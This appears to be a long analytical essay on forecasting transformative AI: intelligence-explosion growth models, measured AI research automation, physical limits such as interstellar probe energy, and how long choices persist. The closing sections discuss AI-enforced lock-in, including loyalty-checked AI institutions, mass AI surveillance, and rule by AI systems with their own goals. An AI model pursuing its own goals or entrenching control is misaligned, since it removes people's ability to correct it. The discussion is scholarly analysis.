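In the top row, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Physical limits would intervene, and *r* must eventually fall below 1. A less obvious obstacle, he points out, is that each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise there is time for only a finite number of generations, which can add only a finite amount, however large the improvement in each.

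Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. If every generation needed three months, only six would fit into those 19 months. Developers might shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Ord's result mainly rules out treating the infinity in the equations as a prediction. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and governments could struggle to keep up.

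Forethought's estimates from 2025 reflect this uncertainty. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that a software loop would make progress accelerate. In their scenario without the loop, the efficiency of training algorithms doubles each year for a decade, a thousandfold gain; with it, efficiency rises eightfold each year, a billionfold gain. In a separate Forethought paper that year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of the explosion, assuming AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These estimates come from a model whose inputs are judgements, so a reader who is more pessimistic about *r* can reasonably reject them.

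### A century in a decade without self-improvement

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument for a century of technological progress in a decade does not depend on *r* being above 1. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run such systems was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these could support 25 times as many AI systems each year. That increase of 2,400% is 600 times an increase of 4%, which is why they say AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's.

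Fast growth from a very small base adds little at first, so the ratio matters only once AI does a substantial share of research. Suppose AI systems do as much research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. A year later, on these trends, there would be the equivalent of 10.4 million human researchers and 250 million AI researchers. The decade in question begins after AI matches human research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within twenty years and could happen much sooner.

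They then ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. For the economy as a whole they use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so *r* is only about 0.3. Research effort must jump 21.5-fold to raise the pace of progress tenfold at once, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%, to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over a decade that growth multiplies effort by a further 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

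Even in the conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, AI research effort increases fivefold a year. Over the decade it increases ten-million-fold, which in the model produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The margin is very large, but it depends on the trends lasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than it has until now. But at that slower rate, 24% a year, AI's research effort would grow less than ninefold in a decade, far short of 620-fold. Their case requires AI research effort to keep doubling roughly every year long after it has matched human effort.

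### Experiments and equipment

More thinking does not supply laboratories or shorten a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by treating research as about 70% cognitive and 30% physical, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If the physical part did not grow, cognitive effort would have to rise about 7,000-fold under their formula, instead of 620-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario.

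That formula assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment. In a footnote, they try a harsher assumption, under which researchers first do the tasks that can run in parallel, then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about thirteenfold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear on this assumption. So the disagreement is more about how much a researcher can achieve while waiting for a result than about how many artificial researchers there will be.

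MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could learn more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones very carefully. Slow fields also need not hold back the average rate of progress if faster ones advance far enough. This answers an objection about the average, but particular advances in slow fields, such as a new vaccine, could still take a long time.

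Robots could eventually supply more of the physical labour. In one example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are always building more factories, so the total doubles about every two and a half years. Growth like that would transform the economy, but it requires first building robots that can run the factories.

Software research has a physical limit too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could operate the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, each artificial researcher would have thousands of times less computing power to experiment with than a human researcher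 has today.

Whether that would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it remains possible if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that algorithms for the main training stage have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The gap is a reason to worry that better algorithms will bring smaller gains if companies stop adding chips.

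Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, training would still take half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing code run faster, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

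Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but checking an answer in biology often requires a real experiment. In a later paper, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Davidson concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

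### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products across the economy. Each step has its own pace, and most of the economic effects come with the last one. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades as well, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence.

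Firms' reports so far fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their reports about the past are stronger evidence than their forecasts, which may be poor because the technology is changing so fast.

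Slow diffusion is a better argument against sudden abundance than against an explosion in AI research or a sudden shift in power. An explosion in AI research needs only a handful of companies to adopt the technology, and they already use their own systems every day. Some dangerous uses do not depend on wide adoption either. A government could acquire a decisive cyber weapon while most hospitals and law firms carried on much as before.

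Public opposition could also slow the supply of chips and electricity. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries that hold back to face strong economic and military pressure to catch up, but that pressure may take years to change a planning decision.

### What has been measured

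METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the faster trend to suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take months.

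Small differences in the trend greatly change the forecast. Going from 16 hours to about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, requires five doublings, which would take 15 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. METR also warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend has become hardest to check when it matters most. Tasks with a clear goal and quick scoring are also easier than most research, in which people must decide what is worth trying and coordinate with colleagues.

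Internal figures from AI companies show AI doing more of their work. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

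Faster coding and higher reported productivity don't measure how fast AI itself is improving. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would get only twice as much done. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

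Their paper is the most useful attempt to connect such figures to the growth models. They ask whether better AI raises research productivity enough for the loop to accelerate with no increase in human labour or computing power. As a measure of ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so a 1% increase in research effort eventually yields about a 1% increase in efficiency.
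- A 1% increase in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point, or about 4% if productivity only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining in this sense, though they think the gain per point is rising.

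The result is sensitive to the first input. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Anthropic's self-reported gain would then exceed the threshold, though METR's lower figures would still fall short. However, the threshold would rise if research inputs are now growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests they may be. The calculation is better evidence that the question can be measured than that the world is safely below the threshold. Companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

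Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They also list current weaknesses, such as GPT-6's failure on some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The 2026 evidence supports rapid automation of AI research much more strongly than an explosion, and the step from automated AI research to a century of general technological progress remains largely untested.

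### Speed and the long run

Speed matters for the long run partly because it can turn a small lead into a large one. If one company is three months ahead of another and software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress becomes ten times faster and the rival stays three months behind, that ratio grows to about 100. This could give the leader great power over everyone else, or the rival could copy the new methods within weeks and close most of the gap. The growth models are not enough to predict which would happen, because that depends on secrecy, espionage, law and how hard the systems are to imitate.

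Acceleration can also be limited to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues think the first self-sustaining gains are more likely in programming and mathematics than in messier work. AI might then solve old mathematical problems and find new software vulnerabilities while progress remained slow in diplomacy, or in understanding which artificial minds deserve moral concern. A single number for "AI progress" would not show this difference, which would matter greatly to anyone writing rules for digital minds.

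Faster change does not necessarily lead to a different outcome. Two civilisations could reach the same technology, one in ten years and the other in a thousand, and both could end up free or both under a dictator. Speed does affect how much time people have to negotiate, notice mistakes and correct them before a decision becomes hard to reverse. Estimates of *r* can help a government judge whether it has years or months to do this, but not who should hold power afterwards or what a good society would do with the technology.

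## Reasoning from physical limits and possible technologies

Physicists can sometimes work out where a change must stop, or what a future machine could do, without a growth model to estimate how fast technology might change. For example, using energy releases heat, which Earth has to radiate away, and it can radiate more only by getting hotter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of fusion plants that produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. However clean they were, they would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That is over four thousand times as much power as people use now, but if energy use doubled every thirty years, it would reach that level in under four centuries. Energy use on Earth must therefore level off fairly soon by historical standards, unless people move industry into space or shade the planet from the Sun.

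This conclusion sets an upper limit on what people can do, and reaching it doesn't require guessing the next invention. The same method can also set a lower limit, by showing that a future civilisation could do a particular thing.

### The completion conjecture

A floor matters for the long run only if somebody eventually builds the technology in question. Bostrom expects this because of his technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", civilisation will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

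Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. A neglected field benefits from better instruments and theories developed elsewhere, until a small effort is enough to complete the remaining work.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. First, some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people to reach, however long they tried. It would have to require something like an enormously complex system that fails if any part is wrong, and that engineers can neither test in pieces nor improve by trial and error. Second, people might never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could have and research continues elsewhere. This might happen if a treatment required experiments on embryos and every later society forbade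 them.

Writers on the long-run future use "technological maturity" to mean the state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all physically possible basic capabilities. According to one conjecture, any civilisation that survives and keeps doing research will eventually reach this state. The conjecture sets no deadline, so the absence of some technology after a thousand years would not refute it.

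### Designs that nobody can build yet

The engineer Eric Drexler studied what future technologies could do using a method he called theoretical applied science, or exploratory engineering. The researcher designs a system on paper and uses well-tested physical laws to calculate how it would perform. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied this method to molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by placing molecules precisely. His analysis of bearings, gears and computers on this scale included how far heat would shake the parts out of position, how much energy friction would waste and how often a machine would put a molecule in the wrong place.

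An ordinary engineer has to specify a product that a factory can make now, but a researcher who only wants to know whether something is possible can leave out much of the detail and allow generous safety margins, because only one version has to work. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) therefore describes the results of such research as lower bounds. Later engineers should be able to do at least this well, and may find much better designs.

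Drexler's model for this work is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who showed by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. As Fourmilab notes in a review of a later book by Drexler, Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems. He relied on the rocket equation,

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where Δ*v* is the change in speed, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. In modern figures, hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, and getting to orbit takes roughly 9. The full rocket must then weigh about 7.4 times as much as the empty one. That is hard to build, but no physical law forbids it. Soviet engineers reached orbit in 1957, with kerosene instead of hydrogen.

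Tsiolkovsky's example can make this kind of reasoning look more reliable than it is, because people remember him for being right and forget the designs that obeyed the laws of physics but came to nothing. Molecular manufacturing is a harder test. Fifteen years after *Nanosystems*, Bostrom reported that experts still disagreed about whether it was feasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some form of it must be feasible, because living cells already build proteins molecule by molecule.

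The physicist Richard Jones accepts only part of that argument. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, he agrees that people will be able to make working devices on the scale of single molecules. But in *NanoDebate* (2005) he argued that biology doesn't show that Drexler's designs would work. The machines in a cell are floppy and molecules constantly jostle them, whereas Drexler proposed something much closer to ordinary mechanical engineering. Jones seems right that an example from nature gives much more support to designs that resemble it than to designs that don't.

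### Ten billion probes

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this kind of reasoning to the settlement of other galaxies. They say that civilisation could reach about ten billion galaxies, and that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They cite *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which works out how such a launch might be done.

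The energy of a moving object of mass *m* is

*E* = (γ − 1) × *mc*², with γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is its speed and *c* the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, γ is 7.09. One kilogram therefore needs 6.09 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁷, which is as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT release. Ten billion probes need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it produces enough in just over 14 seconds. Humanity, which uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, would need about nine million years.

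This is the smallest amount of energy that could possibly do the job. The table adds the main omissions one at a time, using Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions but keeping the figure of ten billion galaxies. (They themselves count only about four billion within reach at this speed.)

| Added at each step | Total time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|
| Energy of motion of ten billion 1 kg probes | 14 seconds |
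| Losses in collecting sunlight and launching | 86 seconds |
| 40 probes for each galaxy | 58 minutes |
| Antimatter rockets for slowing down, at 5 kg a probe | 5.6 hours |
| A payload of 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams | 10,600 years |

The second row assumes that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight and the launcher passes on half of that. At 99% of light speed, a dust speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume 40 probes are sent to each galaxy, so that at least one should arrive.

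The one-kilogram probe has no rocket for slowing down, so it suits only the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would do much of the braking. To stop anywhere nearer, a probe has to carry fuel, and under the relativistic rocket equation its launch mass depends heavily on which fuel it uses. To stop a 30-gram payload from 99% of light speed, an antimatter probe needs a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 5. A fusion probe would need over a billion tonnes, and a fission probe would need more than the mass of Jupiter. They therefore give fusion probes a speed of 80% of light speed, and this version takes the six hours in their title. The energy estimate for antimatter probes is also optimistic, since it counts the fuel at the energy equivalent of its mass, while physicists today can make antimatter only in minute amounts and at enormous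 cost.

The payload is the largest uncertainty in the table. It must land on an asteroid after billions of years in flight, build solar collectors and factories out of rock, and then make more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree. The 500-tonne figure comes from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Nobody has yet built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. The last row is probably too high, because large probes could carry shielding and might need fewer spares, but it shows how much the results depend on the assumed payload mass.

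Collecting the Sun's whole output would itself be a huge project. Armstrong and Sandberg would take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the power from each batch of mirrors to mine material for the next. They calculate this would take 31 years. Just lifting Mercury's material against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, over 300 times the energy needed for the ten billion probes. A civilisation willing to wait could build far fewer collectors. Collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's light would gather enough energy for the probes, equal to 14 seconds of the Sun's total output, in under six months.

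Energy therefore looks like a minor obstacle for a civilisation with a large industry in space. Even 10,600 years is short compared with a journey of billions of years. Dust is a more serious problem, because the number of spare probes needed rises exponentially with its density. For the farthest galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg's formula gives about 31 probes for one arrival, but about 700 trillion if there is ten times as much dust. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points in their design.

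We can partly check Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation against the fact that nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. They did the calculation mainly to sharpen this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox. If they are right, a civilisation in any of about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if it had launched probes at half the speed of light two billion years ago. One explanation for why we have seen none is that technology can't advance nearly as far as they assume. They doubt this because the same limit would have to stop every species everywhere. Intelligent life may instead be very rare, so the lack of any sign of aliens is only weak evidence against the calculation.

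### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against trying to predict the course of history. His main targets were thinkers such as Marx who claimed to have found the laws of historical development. The argument has three steps.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
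3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step depends on the logical point that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover next century would already have discovered it.

Drexler's method seems to avoid this problem. In *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" instead of the consequences of human actions. Tsiolkovsky, for example, did not have to foresee any discoveries in metallurgy to show that a rocket could reach orbit. Popper could have accepted this method, because he objected to unconditional prophecies about history but allowed predictions about what would happen under stated conditions.

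The reply is weaker for ceilings than for floors. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun could not keep the Earth warm for many million years more unless it had an unknown source of energy. That source turned out to be nuclear fusion, and the Sun should last for billions of years. New knowledge had removed the ceiling, as Popper would lead us to expect. Floors are safer because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. Rockets designed using Newton's laws still work, even though Einstein corrected those laws. A floor can still fail if the designer has overlooked an obstacle, as Armstrong and Sandberg may have done with dust.

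A larger difficulty is predicting what people will build from what they could build. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing a device is compatible with known physics is much easier than estimating when or whether anyone could build it. They deal with this by assuming that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate any task they can perform. Both assumptions generalise from the history of technology, as does Bostrom's conjecture. Popper's argument applies to these generalisations, but not to the physics.

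A lower bound on what technology could achieve can be useful even if people may never reach it. For example, a government that learns a dangerous microbe is physically possible can stockpile protective equipment without knowing whether anyone will create the microbe.

### Foreseeing the end but not the middle

Bostrom's traveller is easier to locate at the end of her journey than in the middle because all her possible routes lead to the same place. Similarly, it is much easier to predict how far interstellar probes could ever travel than when the first one will leave. No probe can travel faster than light, whoever sends it and whenever it leaves, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. A probe launched now at 99% of light speed could never reach a galaxy that is currently more than about 13 billion light years away. The date of the first launch depends on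 budgets, wars and the interests of whoever is in charge.

The comparison works only if the traveller has a single destination and nothing stops her on the way. Civilisation has several possible destinations, including extinction and a permanent halt to research. Physics can help describe technological maturity but is little help in estimating the chance of reaching it.

### Capability and use

Bostrom also warns that having a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. American astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and nobody went back for more than fifty years. A molecular factory of the kind Drexler imagined could make cell-repair devices, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could also make "mirrored" bacteria that the immune system has little defence against.

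Armstrong and Sandberg are more willing to predict that such capabilities would be used. They argue that as energy becomes abundant, some group will want to settle other galaxies, and one group is enough. It might be utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives, a religious movement, or people fleeing an oppressive government. That government might in turn send "police probes" to every galaxy to stop anyone escaping, even if it had no other use for those galaxies. The argument that somebody would try is reasonable, although a government that controlled all the solar collectors could refuse to supply the energy. But it gives no reason to expect utilitarians to reach other galaxies before a government's police probes do.

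## How long the effects of a choice can last

Few political decisions leave a clear trace after two or three centuries. A successor repeals the law, an invader abolishes the state, or everyone else adopts the same reform, so it no longer matters who adopted it first. The case for considering long-run questions now depends on at least some coming decisions being exceptions.

### Effects that fade at a steady rate

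*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) reduces much of the problem to one number. Suppose reformers put the world into a better state. Each year afterwards, there is the same chance, *r*, of an event that makes their work irrelevant. Some such events destroy the better state, as when a dictator tears up a constitution. Others would have brought it about anyway, as when a country that missed a reform adopts it fifty years later. So if reformers win a right that every country was about to grant, the right may last for ever, but the difference they made is short-lived.

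The chance that the effect survives *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and on average it lasts 1/*r* years.

| Yearly chance of a nullifying event (*r*) | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.01% makes the effect last a hundred times as long. Its value can rise by much more, because a larger civilisation may be there to benefit. In simplified form, Tarsney writes the expected value of an act as

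EV = *p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is how much the act raises the probability of the better state, and *v*(*t*) is how much better that state is, per year, at time *t*. The integral runs from a thousand years from now, where he puts the start of the far future, to the time when life becomes impossible.

Tarsney uses the formula to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health spending in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending on preventing extinction slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. To estimate the size of that increase, he supposes that humanity could raise the chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole thousand years. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too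 pessimistic.

If people never leave the solar system and live much as they do now, each year of survival is worth about 6 billion years of healthy life. The integral is then roughly 6 billion divided by *r*, and the two grants tie when *r* is one in 83 million a year, which is a very demanding standard for a civilisation on one planet. If people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million of them, the grants tie at about one in 7,400 a year. In that case, lowering *r* from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the value of the extinction grant by 2.7 million, because a civilisation that lasts longer also fills more space.

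Both thresholds depend heavily on *p*. If $1 million instead cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day held a hundred times as much well-being as Earth does now, the extinction grant would be the better choice whenever *r* was below about 0.6% a year, even if no one ever settled other stars. The figure of 0.000135 applies to one grant under one set of mostly pessimistic guesses, and it wouldn't carry over to, say, a treaty on digital minds.

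Tarsney doesn't try to estimate *r*. He is fairly confident that it is below 1% a year, and he can't rule out values so small that no such event would be likely in a hundred trillion years. This uncertainty helps the case for the far future. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The effect then has a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it will very probably last that long if the rate is 0.01%. Averaging the two rates to get 0.505% would wrongly put the chance at 0.6%. By similar reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of interstellar settlement, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is then a millionth or less, is enough for the extinction grant to beat public health by more than forty to one.

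He is rightly uneasy about this result, because almost all the value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and the chance that the money changes anything is also minuscule. A better argument for caring about the far future would give a positive reason to think that *r* is low.

### Slave ships and ploughs

Some economists believe they have found effects that fade very slowly. Nathan Nunn reported in 2008 that the African countries that lost the most people relative to their land area in the slave trades between 1400 and 1900 are, on average, the poorest today. In 2013 Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn studied the plough, which takes more upper-body strength than the hoe and so favoured men's labour in the fields. Where people's ancestors used the plough, fewer women now work outside the home, and more people say that men should get jobs first when jobs are scarce.

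Such studies usually report very strong correlations, too strong to be explained by a lucky choice of variables. But places near each other tend to be alike in most respects. Two unrelated things that vary gradually from place to place, such as medieval heresy trials and modern incomes, will therefore often correlate by chance, either positively or negatively. A standard test will overstate the evidence for a link because it treats each town as a separate piece of evidence, even when neighbouring towns are alike.

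*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) generated pairs of random landscapes, in which nearby places resembled each other, and tested whether one "explained" the other. When the correlation between places faded out over about a third of the map's width, nearly half of the unrelated pairs passed a test that only 5% should pass. On a map of historical African tribal areas, with correlation gone after 1,000 kilometres, almost a quarter of the pairs gave results that would normally arise by chance less than once in a million tries. Of 27 published studies, only about a quarter had a main result that held up.

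That first test may seem unfair because it used each study's simplest regression, without added controls. In a 2024 paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly took 30 studies with their full controls and added a correction for broad geographical trends. Four results remained significant at the 10% level, two of them also at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three at the 10% level. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly found that simple corrections for such trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

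Persistence researchers have some good replies. One is that a failed test doesn't show that there was no effect. Conley and Kelly agree, and say the data can't establish whether the legacies of history are overwhelming or trivial. Another is that a study can use several kinds of evidence. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn also compared children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country but whose ancestors had farmed differently, and found the same pattern. This rules out many differences between places as explanations, but the ancestral homelands are still close to one another, so part of the objection still applies.

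Even if Nunn and his colleagues are right, their results support only part of the premise. An effect that has lasted 500 years is compatible with a yearly rate of 0.2% or of 0.0002%, and economists tend to study events that left a trace. No one intended these effects either. The first farmers to use a plough could not have guessed that it might influence who worked in offices thousands of years later. Someone who wants to improve the long run needs effects that are both lasting and foreseeable.

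### The lives of constitutions

Constitutions are a closer test, because their drafters usually want them to last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted about 19 years on average. If a constitution's risk of ending is the same every year, that risk is about 5% a year.

Some constitutions must be much sturdier than others. If every constitution had a 5% risk of failing each year, the chance of a given one lasting as long as the American one has would be about one in 260,000. The average lifespan of 19 years mostly reflects the fragile constitutions that fail early, so a drafter who knew what made the sturdy ones last could hope to do far better.

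How long a choice lasts also depends on what one wants to preserve. France has replaced its constitution more than a dozen times since the Revolution, while its civil code of 1804 is still in force, though much amended. The American Constitution has survived as a document, but it once protected slavery and now forbids it. Most people who worry about the long run care more about changes like that than about how long the document has lasted.

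### How AI could slow the decay

All these institutions depended on people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023; first circulated in 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call a feature locked in if its long-run fate was open before some moment and is much less open after it. They claim that such long-lasting institutions would be feasible with enough investment, but largely leave open whether anyone would want to create them.

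Their first argument is about memory. The people who wrote the Bible left only a text, so nobody can ask them about a dilemma that new technology has raised. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind that had spent a long time learning from the founders how to handle difficult cases, and run a fresh copy whenever an unclear case arose. Computers can also store data with almost no errors. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million checks. Keeping copies on several continents protects the data against fires and earthquakes.

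Preserving a goal perfectly achieves nothing unless somebody carries it out. Past rulers relied on soldiers and officials with aims of their own, and many fell when those people changed sides. Finnveden and colleagues expect that engineers could eventually make AI systems loyal to a fixed goal. They argue that this is easier than the usual alignment problem because the systems only need to be about as capable as people, and an institution without competitors could use slow and expensive checks. To stop goals from shifting as the systems learn, the institution could frequently reset the systems to a thoroughly tested state. Systems that had learned less, and so had less chance to change, could supervise those that had to learn a lot on the job.

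The institution must also be impossible to overthrow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then watch potential rebels as closely as it liked. In 2022, computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, using AI to watch each of 8 billion people constantly would have cost some $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's output, so full surveillance depends on computing becoming perhaps a hundred times cheaper. The three authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

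Natural disasters would remain a threat. Toby Ord has put the risk that one destroys human civilisation for good at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, an institution that faced no other danger would last a million years on average. AI systems with their own power supply should also survive many disasters that would starve people.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps about memory and dominance solid, and the step about loyalty somewhat less certain. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They think that if engineers never solve the loyalty problem, the likely alternative is rule by AI systems with their own goals, which might be just as permanent.

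### A short hold on power

MacAskill takes up this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on which way it went at some earlier point. He wants to identify events that could easily go either way, whose effects would last for much of civilisation's remaining life, and which people can judge in advance to be good or bad. He prefers the idea of persistent path-dependence to lock-in because powerful people might remain free to change course but never want to.

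AI-run institutions are only one way this could happen. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values survive, but MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have trained a close AI imitation of himself and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime that designed its own citizens could make them content, so it would not need to watch them. Even a well-meaning society could end moral progress by building its current morals into every new mind, if that progress depends on young people who don't share their elders' views.

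A government could gain permanent control in stages. It might first secure its hold on power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Control can become permanent only if the risk of losing it falls fast enough. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure and lasts twice as long as the one before, the government has about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which take over 10,000 years, but it will eventually lose power. If the chance of failure also halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, there is an 81% chance that it never loses power. Tarsney assumes that *r* is constant, which rules out this possibility.

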